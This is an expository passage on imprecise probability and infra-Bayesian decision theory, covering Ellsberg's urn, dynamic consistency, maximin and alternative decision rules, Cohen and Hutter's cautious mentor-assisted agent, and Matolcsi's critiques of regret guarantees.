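Sometimes intervals fail to narrow when they should. As an earlier section noted, a learner that admits every prior learns nothing from data, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Seeing 16 heads in 20 tosses multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by about 17 million. But if the prior probability of 80% was one in ten billion, the posterior is still below 0.002. The set also includes ever smaller priors, so the lower end of the interval stays at zero.

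Walley accepted this result as appropriate for complete ignorance and recommended less extreme sets, such as the imprecise Dirichlet model, in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief, while others suggest discarding priors that gave the data a very small probability. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes constraints on the set as a whole to deal with belief inertia and violations of reflection.

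Belief inertia also does less harm if the learner chooses its policy in advance. Suppose the learner in the example must predict the 21st toss and admits every prior. If it updates each prior and then applies maximin, the probability of heads still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so it guesses at random and is right half the time. But the policy of predicting whichever face was more common in the first 20 tosses is right about 79.9% of the time under either hypothesis, and so under every prior. Maximin applied to whole policies selects this one, so the learner's behaviour depends on the data even though its probability intervals never narrow.

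### A reversal in the three-colour urn

The conflict between advance plans and later choices is clearest in Ellsberg's second example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability b of drawing black may be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − b.

The learner first compares two bets that each pay 1 for a win. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, which may be as low as 1/3. The maximin rule therefore selects "black or yellow".

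Now someone draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets the learner choose again. Only the choice between red and black still matters. If the learner updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + b),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the learner now wants red. Had the ball been yellow, both bets would have won. The learner has therefore abandoned its plan in the only case where the plan made a difference. (If it could toss a coin to choose between red and black, it would do that, which also departs from the plan.)

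A trader could profit from this. Suppose each winning bet pays $100 and the learner holds a bet on "red or yellow". It would pay $20 to exchange this for a bet on "black or yellow", because that raises its lower expectation from about $33 to $67 before the fee. If the learner then finds out that the ball is not yellow, it would pay another $20 to exchange black for red, which leaves it with its original bet and $40 poorer. If the ball is yellow, the learner wins the same $100 it would have won without trading, but has paid $20.

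A learner that foresees the second exchange refuses the first and so loses no money to the trader. But it is left with a bet whose lower expectation is $33, although a plan worth $67 was available. It would pay up to about $33 for a way to commit to that plan.

### Enlarging the set until it is rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, examine the same urn. They assume that preferences at every stage satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and do not depend on what would happen in cases the news has ruled out. They prove that such preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the credal set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. In a rectangular set, any admissible probabilities for the next piece of news can go with any admissible probabilities for what follows it. This condition makes the robust Bellman equation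 correct.

In the urn, let m be the probability of the news "not yellow" and r the probability of red given that news. Each may be anything from 1/3 to 1, but the original set links them, because their product must equal 1/3, the known share of red balls. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one allows every combination of m and r. The lower expectations in advance become

- "black or yellow": min of 1 − mr = 0
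- "red or yellow": min of 1 − m(1 − r) = 1/3.

The learner now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and still wants red after the news, so it is consistent. However, the probability of red in its set now ranges from 1/9 to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red. A narrower range for b also causes trouble. When Epstein and Schneider let b vary only from 1/6 to 1/2, the enlargement reduces the minimum probability of "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/2.

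The same repair removes dilation in the example with two coins, but it has a similar drawback. In the smallest rectangular set, the fair coin's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 before the news. This satisfies White's reflection argument, but the learner no longer values a bet on a coin it knows to be fair.

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for this urn, but defend it for settings where beliefs naturally concern one step at a time. For example, a price might rise or fall by one unit each day, with the probability of a rise between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever happened before. The set of all such processes is already rectangular, so it doesn't need to be enlarged to make choices consistent. They also distinguish the set of models that an agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which may be larger because it also reflects how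 she plans.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which the learner receives information. If the learner in the urn example first hears whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular. The probability of red is 1/3 in every distribution, and if the ball is not red, the probability of black may be anything from 0 to 1.

### Keeping the payoff of the excluded branch

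The infra-Bayesian update leaves the original set as it is and changes what the learner remembers. Suppose the learner observes an event L, and let g be the payoff that its plan would have given if L had not happened. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the update replaces each distribution P by a pair,

P → (P restricted to L, E_P[g × 1_not L]),

where 1_not L is 1 if L does not happen and 0 otherwise. The first part keeps the probabilities of the cases that are still possible, without dividing them by their sum. The second is a constant, the expected payoff from the branch that the observation ruled out. After the update, a payoff f has the value

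min over P in K of (E_P[f × 1_L] + E_P[g × 1_not L]).

Finally, the learner rescales these values so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. It subtracts the value of the certain payoff of 0 from every value, then divides by the difference between the original values of the two certain payoffs. This doesn't change which option ranks highest. At the next observation, the learner restricts each pair again and adds the newly excluded payoff to that pair's constant.

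In the urn, L is "not yellow". Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so g is 1 and the constant is the probability of yellow, 2/3 − b. Before rescaling,

- black is worth the minimum of b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3
- red is worth the minimum of 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3.

These are the values the two bets had in advance, so the learner keeps to its plan and chooses black. Rescaling changes nothing in this case. The values match the advance values because the formula computes the advance value of a plan that pays f if L happens and g otherwise. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every option, so it has no effect and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

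The drawback is that choices now depend on what the bets would have paid in cases the learner knows did not occur. Suppose both bets would have paid the same amount g, between 0 and 1, if the ball were yellow. Once the learner finds out that the ball is not yellow, black is worth 2g/3 before rescaling and red is still worth 1/3. The learner chooses black if g is above one half and red if g is below it. Two learners with the same credal set and the same news could therefore choose differently between the same two bets because of a prize that neither can still win. Epstein and Schneider's first axiom rules this out.

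A defender can answer that the prize on yellow was part of the reason for choosing black. It protected the learner against an urn with few black balls, because such an urn has many yellow ones. Someone who judges the plan by its value at the outset has no reason to drop black merely because the prize on yellow can no longer be won.

Some decision theorists want excluded cases to matter for another reason. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to people it predicts would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs $100. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* lists this among the problems its decision theory handles well when the agent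 faces them repeatedly. The example won't persuade someone who thinks it irrational to pay after tails.

### Elga's two bets

Inconsistency over time may seem possible even when no news arrives. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes an agent who receives two offers in quick succession. Both concern some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
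- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent cares only about money, knows that both bets will be offered and learns nothing about H between the two offers. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

Suppose her probability p for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which may be as low as −$5. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which may be as low as −$7.50. A maximin agent who judges each bet alone refuses both. An agent with a single probability would accept at least one, because the two expected values sum to $5, so at least one must be positive.

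The maximin agent avoids the loss if she compares whole policies. Refusing both bets is worth $0, taking only A is worth −$5, taking only B is worth −$7.50, and taking both is worth $5. She therefore plans to take both, and she doesn't need to bind herself to that plan. Once she holds A, adding B replaces a position worth −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so she will want B when it is offered. She can foresee this, so she accepts A.

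Elga considers several rules that take more than a single bet into account. Under one, refusing A narrows the agent's probability for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she then accepts B. He objects that her choice of bet is no evidence about H. Under another, she forms a plan when she refuses A and must follow it. Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a superstition. He gives the case of Sally, who in one situation is offered B after refusing A, and in another is offered only B. B has the same consequences in both, so he argues that rationality should not require her to accept it in only one of them.

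Sally's case does not refute the maximin agent described above, who would refuse B in both situations and avoids the first one by accepting A. But a defender of Elga could ask why this agent would accept B if she already held A and refuse it if she didn't. B would add or subtract the same amounts of money either way, and every dollar is assumed to be worth the same to her. The maximin answer is that A hedges B. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory began with this disagreement over the independence axiom, so the two bets do not settle it.

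Elga also objects to rules that derive exact prices from vague evidence. For an agent who values bets by the midpoint of her interval, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Elga argues that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% should not support a price of exactly $45. Maximin faces a similar objection because it sets a buying price of exactly $10 and a selling price of exactly $80. The gap between the two prices reflects the vagueness of the evidence, but the ends of the interval are as precise as any prior.

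A more practical advantage of a single probability is that it requires no foresight. If the maximin agent did not know that B was coming, she would refuse A and then B. Elga's example rules this out because she is told everything in advance, but people often don't know which offers they will get later.

Other philosophers reject Elga's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) and two other critics identified a decision rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele argue that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014). *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) even argues that choices at different times are evidence for imprecise beliefs.

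### Which requirement to give up

In the urn example, a learner cannot meet three attractive requirements at once: holding Ellsberg's preferences in advance (red over black, but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow"), being dynamically consistent, and ignoring what would have happened in excluded cases. After the news "not yellow", dynamic consistency requires choosing red in the first pair of bets and black in the second. But the two pairs differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid, so a learner that ignores excluded cases must choose the same way in both.

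The table gives the values of the bets when a yellow ball pays 1. The single prior in the first row assigns equal probability to black and yellow.

| Approach | "Black or yellow" in advance | "Red or yellow" in advance | Black after the news | Red after the news | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Ellsberg's preferences |
| Credal set, each distribution updated separately | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Dynamic consistency |
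| Smallest rectangular set | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Ellsberg's preference for "black or yellow" |
| Infra-Bayesian update, before rescaling | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Ignoring excluded cases |

Sets of probabilities therefore allow consistent choices, but a Bayesian can fairly say that a single prior achieves consistency without either repair. This is a reason to prefer a single prior only for someone who is willing to be indifferent between the bets in the first row.

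The infra-Bayesian update takes past possibilities into account, which may be only a minor drawback for a program. A designer who chooses the program's whole policy in advance wants it to carry out that policy and doesn't need it to reconsider at each step whether those possibilities should count. However, comparing all policies directly is rarely feasible. With two actions and two possible observations per round, ten rounds allow 2^1023 deterministic policies that choose an action after every sequence of observations. A rectangular set lets the program work backwards one step at a time instead. The infra-Bayesian update lets it evaluate later choices without recomputing the branches that observations have ruled out, but it must already have settled what it would have done in them.

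## What does caution cost?

A learner can follow a worst-case plan consistently and still get little reward. The maximin learner, for example, predicted only half of the alternating bits correctly. Critics of worst-case choice say this is typical, because the worst case rarely happens and a learner that always prepares for it gives up reward in ordinary conditions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that an extreme form of pessimism, maximizing the worst total reward that could occur, did more harm than good.

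### The trap experiment

Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents on a problem designed to make caution valuable. Each agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, one that succeeds with probability 0.7 and one that succeeds with probability 0.3. It doesn't know at first which is which. A success gives a reward of 1. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the action that succeeds more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1000.

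The reported regrets fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster each time the agent takes the trapped action. In a risky world, that action therefore earns an average of 0.7 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.3 per round, 9.6 less than the other action earns. In a safe world, it earns 0.4 more per round than the other action.

The infra-Bayesian agent allows for both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities, but it has an ordinary prior about which action succeeds more often. The Bayesian agents share that prior and also assign a probability to the world being risky. The benchmark for regret is the best policy for the true world. The table gives the results for "greedy" Bayesians, which always take the action with the highest expected reward. The catastrophe rate is the share of runs with at least one disaster.

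| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior risk 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior risk 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior risk 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically took the trapped action once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept taking it until the first disaster, from which it learned that the world was risky. Thompson sampling hardly helped with the wrong prior, and the median regret was still 595.2. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

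In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. This corresponds to taking the inferior action in 99 of the 100 rounds. The agent found out which action succeeded more often and then avoided it. Its caution reduced its reward by more than half, from a possible 70 to about 30.

The wrong prior in this experiment is extreme, and the table includes no intermediate one. Suppose a greedy Bayesian gives probability α to the world being risky. The action that succeeds more often is worth 0.7 − 10α per round and the other 0.3, so the Bayesian avoids the first action whenever α is above 0.04. With a prior of one half, it would make essentially the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent for the whole run, because even 100 plays without a disaster would leave α at about 0.27. It would also lose the same reward in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian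 agent's advantage is therefore over Bayesians who put the probability of a risky world below about 4% when it is really far higher.

The experiment also does not test misspecification in the strict sense, because both kinds of world are in every agent's model class and the unsuccessful Bayesian only gives them the wrong weights. The result depends on the size of the disaster too. If it were −30 instead of −1000, the action with the higher success rate would be better even in a risky world, and a maximin agent would take it. Aryal and colleagues, who presented their program at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, call it a proof of concept, and it handles only small problems without states.

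### The width of the credal set

The infra-Bayesian agent gave up so much reward in safe worlds because its credal set allowed any probability of risk from 0 to 1. Suppose a learner knows which action succeeds more often and that the probability of a risky world is at most u. The lower expectation of that action is 0.7 − 10u, while the other action's average is known to be 0.3. If u is 0.03, the lower expectation is 0.4, so the learner takes the first action and earns 0.7 per round in a safe world. If u is 0.05, the lower expectation is 0.2, so the learner switches to the other action and earns only 0.3. Raising u from 0.05 to 1 has no further effect because the learner has already switched.

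The width of the set limits the cost in every problem of this kind. Let P be the true distribution, b the best action under P, and m the maximin choice. If P is in the credal set, then

E_P[m] ≥ lower expectation of m ≥ lower expectation of b ≥ E_P[b] − width,

where the width is the difference between the highest and lowest expected reward of b over the set. The middle step holds because m has the highest lower expectation. Maximin therefore never loses more than this width compared with the best action. With u = 0.05, the width is 0.5 and the loss in a safe world is 0.4.

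Evidence can narrow the set of probabilities enough that caution no longer leads to a worse action. If the learner knew that 74 earlier worlds from the same source had all been safe, it could rule out a risk of 4% or more at 95% confidence, and would then take the better action.

In reply to the charge of excessive pessimism, Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn hypotheses in which particular dangers are limited, because it applies the maximin rule only within each credal hypothesis. For example, an agent that learns an upper limit on the probability of having a stroke in the next few seconds doesn't have to plan as if a stroke were about to happen. On this view, the agent remains pessimistic only about things it does not know and cannot learn.

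The agent in the trap experiment could not benefit from this because its credal set contained both kinds of world. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, the agent could learn that it is true, but only by taking the suspect action. Excluding the risk at 95% confidence takes 299 plays without a disaster. An agent that ran this test and stopped at the first disaster would lose about 910 on average in a risky world, and would need about 2,300 rounds at 0.4 per round to gain as much in a safe one. The test therefore makes little sense over 100 rounds, but an agent that never tested over a million rounds could miss out on 400,000. If a disaster ended the run, no amount of later reward could make up for the test, and the problem would be one of the unlearnable problems from an earlier section.

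### Less pessimistic rules

A decision maker can also keep the credal set and change the decision rule. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules on bets about a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. Five of the paper's six options are enough to show how the rules differ.

| Option | Reward on heads | Reward on tails | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward |
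|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| E | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Without randomization, the maximin choice is E. Choosing E instead of C raises the guaranteed reward by 0.07 but lowers the expected reward by 0.35 if the probability of heads is 0.70. A decision maker who can randomize can guarantee slightly more by choosing B with probability 1/5 and C with probability 4/5, which earns 2.4 on average whatever the coin's bias.

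Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. It rejects D, which is always worse than E, and permits the other four. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, also requires an option to be best under at least one distribution in the set. This excludes E, because B is better when the probability of heads is below 0.4 and C is better when it is 0.4 or above.

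Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility, the stricter rule, with two gambles on a proposition about which the agent knows nothing. One wins $55 if the proposition is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. The agent may also decline both. As with Elga's two bets, at least one gamble has a positive expected value at every probability, so declining is never the best option. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, declining is best for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility permits declining only in the second case. Maximality permits it in both, because it compares options two at a time and neither gamble has a higher expected value than declining at every probability. Levi thinks maximality ignores relevant information about the payoffs. The two rules agree if the agent can randomize freely, but Levi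 considers such problems exceptional.

Both rules often leave several options, and some critics object that this can leave an agent unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one reason to use sets of probabilities is to represent such incomparable options. But an agent that has to act still needs some way to choose. Levi allows it to pick the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation, which here is C. He does not regard this as pessimism, since it only settles a choice that the probabilities left open.

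Hurwicz's rule gives each option a score of w × (lowest expected reward) + (1 − w) × (highest expected reward). The decision maker chooses the weight w. In the example, the rule picks B if w is below 1/7, C if w is between 1/7 and 5/6, and E if w is above 5/6. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes an argument for it by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. They considered someone who knows nothing about which state of the world is true, and imposed four requirements:

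1. Removing options doesn't change the choice, provided that at least one chosen option remains.
2. The names of options and states don't matter.
3. Merging two states in which every option pays the same doesn't matter.
4. The choice respects dominance.

Under further technical conditions, the choice can then depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. This favours Hurwicz's rule but does not determine how much weight to give each of the two outcomes. Giving all states equal probability violates the third requirement. In Denœux's example, an investor who does this picks a different stock after splitting one economic scenario into two, one with life on Mars and one without.

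Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, measured here against the best option for the true probability. E falls short of B by 0.53 if the probability of heads is 0.28, and C falls short of B by 0.60, so the rule picks E. If B is removed, C's largest shortfall drops to 0.10 and E's only to 0.45, so the rule switches to C. This violates Arrow and Hurwicz's first requirement. Levi's two-step procedure also switches when B is removed, but from C to E, because E is then the best option at 0.28 and so becomes E-admissible.

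The smooth rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, puts a prior μ on the distributions in the set. It ranks options by

E_μ[φ(E_P[u])],

where E_P[u] is the option's expected utility under distribution P. If the function φ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If φ curves downwards, low expected utilities count for more. Suppose μ gives equal weight to the two ends of the interval, 0.28 and 0.70, and φ(v) = −e^(−kv). With k = 1, option C is as good as a sure 2.47, so it beats E. With k = 20, C is worth only 2.31 and the rule picks E. As k grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin over the distributions to which μ gives positive weight.

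This choice of φ also guarantees that an option's expected reward is at least its sure equivalent minus ln(1/m)/k, where m is the weight μ gives to the true distribution. With k = 20, the bound for C is 2.28, which is C's lowest expected reward. With k = 1, φ is less curved, so the bound is lower, at 1.78.

In the smooth ambiguity model, μ describes the decision maker's uncertainty and φ describes her attitude to it, a separation that Klibanoff and colleagues see as an advantage. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, disputes this separation using two Ellsberg-style thought experiments. Defenders of the model reply that it handles both experiments naturally.

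| Rule | Choice in the example | Guarantee if the true distribution is in the set | What the decision maker must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | E | Expected reward of at least 2.35 | Nothing |
| Maximality | A, B, C or E | No other option is better under every distribution | A way to choose among the rest |
| E-admissibility | A, B or C | The option is best under some distribution in the set | A way to choose among the rest |
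| Hurwicz's rule | B, C or E | None beyond the chosen option's own lowest value | A weight |
| Minimax regret | E | At most 0.53 below the best option | Nothing |
| Smooth rule | A, B, C or E | With the exponential φ, a floor that depends on m and k | A prior and a function φ |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all agree with expected utility when the credal set contains one distribution. They may also agree when the set still contains many. If evidence narrows the coin's probability of heads to between 0.45 and 0.60, C is the best option throughout the interval, and every rule in the table picks it.

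### Worst cases among the more probable models

Cohen and Hutter limit caution by ignoring improbable models. Their agent is a Bayesian with a prior over models of the world, and it can ask a mentor, such as a human, to act in its place. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total.
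2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the worst-case value is zero.

The share β determines how cautious the agent is. Suppose that, in the first two steps of the trap problem, the agent knows which action succeeds more often and gives the risky world a probability of 0.01. With β = 0.95, it keeps only the safe world and takes the dangerous action, as the Bayesian did. With β = 0.995, it must also keep the risky world, so it avoids that action. This kind of caution can therefore still fail if the prior is wrong enough.

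Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected discounted reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor picks each with probability 1/2, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event. Imagine a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let w_E be the prior probability of this copy. With probability at least

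1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous.

The proof uses the fact that no observation can distinguish the copy from the true world before E happens. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore stays constant. The true world's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, and the same is true of the copy's. A large enough β therefore keeps the copy among the models the agent considers. Any action that caused E would then have a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise asks the mentor.

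This protection may require extreme caution. If w_E is one in a million, guaranteeing 99% safety takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act for a long initial period could raise the true world's probability and so lower the β required. But the theorem applies to harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, so an agent this cautious would also be unlikely to try useful things that nobody has done before.

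The performance results describe only the long run and give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The agent is also intractable unless its model class is very simple. All the theorems assume that the true world is in the model class, because the agent can take the worst case only over models its prior gave some probability.

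## Must one of the credal hypotheses be true?

Cohen and Hutter's theorems require the true world to be in the agent's model class. The regret bounds of Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak require only that the class contain a true credal hypothesis, meaning one whose sets contain every distribution that Nature uses. So the class can contain a true hypothesis even if no hypothesis in it describes the environment exactly.

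The assumption that one of the credal hypotheses is true is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. Over 20 rounds, 1,024 sequences satisfy "every even-numbered bit is 1", whereas an exact description must also get the odd-numbered bits right. A designer can even make the assumption certain to hold by adding the hypothesis "anything may happen". But in the bit problem that hypothesis guarantees only an average reward of 1/2, which guessing by coin toss achieves without any learning, and in a problem where Nature controls the whole reward, it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

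Suppose every thousandth even bit is 0 and all the other even bits are 1. The first 0 refutes "every even bit is 1", and a learner whose only other hypothesis is "anything may happen" is left with a guarantee of 1/2. The hypothesis "at most one 0 among any 100 consecutive even bits" is true and guarantees 0.745, but a learner can benefit from it only if its class includes it. The theorems are therefore useful only if the class contains a hypothesis that is both true and informative. Kosoy thinks this is realistic. She suggests starting from a prior over exact descriptions that is too large to compute with, and replacing each description with a looser credal hypothesis that a computer can handle.

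### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

David Matolcsi tested this hope in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In his first case, the learner chooses in each round between action X, which has a loss of 0, and action Y, which has a loss of 1. It then sees a bit that its actions do not affect. It should always take X.

Suppose that every hypothesis in the class treats the bits as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Consider the policy "take Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and take X forever after the first deviation". If the bits are fair coin tosses, its expected total loss is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Under any other hypothesis in the class, the expected total loss is at most about 2.2, however long the run. The policy's regret per round therefore tends to zero under every hypothesis in the class, but on the alternating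 sequence it loses 1 in every round.

Adding a little noise to the sequence doesn't help, because a variant of the policy keeps taking Y as long as the first n bits contain at most √n immediate repeats and the numbers of zeros and ones differ by at most √n. Over 10,000 bits, this allows up to 100 repeats, while a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

Matolcsi admits the example is contrived, since nobody would design such a policy. But it shows that low regret inside a class does not imply sensible behaviour outside it. A Bayes-optimal learner avoids this mistake if actions don't affect the bits under any of its hypotheses, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Replacing Y with X then always lowers its expected loss. The argument fails once the class includes hypotheses under which Y changes later bits.

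Credal hypotheses do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose the learner now loses 10 for each 1, and each hypothesis specifies only an interval for the probability of a 1. If the upper end of the interval is at most 0.99, the alternating pattern soon breaks under that hypothesis, and the policy's expected loss from taking Y is at most about 200. If the upper end is higher, Nature can make the learner lose more than 9.9 per round on average by always favouring ones. The learner would lose an average of only 6 per round under the alternating pattern, 5 from the ones and 1 from taking Y, so an adverse Nature would not produce it. The policy therefore has low maximin regret on every hypothesis but still fails on the alternating bits.

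### The square-free numbers

Adding finite-state machines to the class would cover the alternating sequence, but some regular sequences would remain outside it. Matolcsi's second case has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere, so it begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Every finite-state machine gives this sequence a probability that tends to zero. An ordinary learner could therefore have low regret on all such machines and still take Y forever on the square-free sequence.

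A credal learner can't do this if its class contains the hypothesis "bits at multiples of 4 and 9 are 0, and the others may be anything". The calculation compares two things Nature could do under this hypothesis.

1. Multiples of 4 or 9 make up 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of all positions. Nature can put a 1 at each of the others, which costs a learner that always takes X an average of 10 × 2/3, or 6.67 per round. Nature can do no worse to that learner.
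2. The share of square-free numbers is 6/π², or about 0.608. If Nature produces the square-free sequence, the ones cost 6.08 per round, and a learner that responds by taking Y loses 7.08.

If a learner had this flaw, nature would choose the square-free sequence, and the learner's regret on the hypothesis would be at least 0.41 per round. A learner with low regret therefore can't have the flaw, even though its class doesn't contain the true sequence.

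The margin is small, and the looser hypothesis "every fourth bit is 0" does not exclude the flaw because it allows a loss of 7.5 per round. A partial hypothesis excludes a mistake only if the mistake adds more loss than the gap between the worst loss the hypothesis allows and the actual loss. When the unexplained events matter more, the hypothesis has to be more detailed. If each 1 caused a loss of 20, the hypothesis would also have to cover multiples of 25. If each 1 caused a loss of 100, it would have to cover multiples of the squares of all primes up to 17, and a machine that tracked its position in that pattern would have about 260 billion states.

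Even when the guarantee applies, it covers the total reward and doesn't ensure that the learner exploits any particular regularity. Matolcsi's *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023) considers a learner that predicts bits, every fourth of which is 0. If Nature can't foresee the learner's random guesses, low regret ensures that the learner gets at least 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 of the bits right. A learner that got every fourth bit wrong and all the others right would score 3/4 and satisfy the guarantee. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the learner gets the fourth bits right. Kosoy replied that a wrong guess on those bits might make other bits easier to guess, and that the learner's overall performance is what matters.

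### Messages in the observations

Matolcsi's third case is the coded message from the section on priors, which contains repeated promises of a reward for an action that brings an immediate loss. The reward never comes, and each promised date is ten times as far away as the last. A Bayesian keeps complying for about 18% of its effective lifetime if it gives the promise a probability of one half and would, if the promise were true, save 10 on the promised date for each 1 it loses now.

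The same thing can happen to a credal learner. Suppose its prior gives high weight to hypotheses on which Nature must send such messages and keep its promises, and very little to any other hypothesis that requires messages. If Nature could choose the bits freely, it would show bad observations, so a message containing good ones seems to be evidence that Nature was forced to send it. The learner therefore trusts the promise and takes Y. Credal sets offer no special protection, because the problem comes from the prior's weights. Matolcsi thinks a prior favouring simple hypotheses might remove the problem for both kinds of learner.

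### When events go better than any hypothesis requires

Matolcsi's main objection concerns good luck that no hypothesis explains. In his story, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand and otherwise expects the worst. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The agent is now so far above the benchmark set by its hypotheses that it would remain above it even after touching the stove, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

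Suppose the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the most informative true hypothesis in the learner's class is "every even bit is 1", which guarantees an expected accuracy of 3/4. As long as the pattern holds, the learner predicts 0, 1, 0, 0 in each group of four rounds. If an odd bit is ever 1, it switches permanently to the safe policy of tossing a coin in odd rounds and predicting 1 in even ones. Its regret on the hypothesis is never more than half a correct prediction. On the alternating sequence, it mispredicts half of the even bits, the only ones that the hypothesis describes. It still gets 7,500 of 10,000 bits right, because its correct guesses in odd rounds make up for these mistakes.

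Matolcsi grants that the problem is smaller if some hypothesis accounts for most of the good outcomes. He therefore considers adding hypotheses that the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per round, for many values of c. If everything else actually causes an average loss of about 3 per round, the hypothesis with c slightly above 3 would leave almost no surplus to waste.

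Such a hypothesis can be simple. For example, the square-free sequence satisfies "at most 650 ones in any 1,000 consecutive rounds". This bound keeps the average loss due to ones at or below 6.5 per round, which rules out the flaw in the previous example without any reference to squares.

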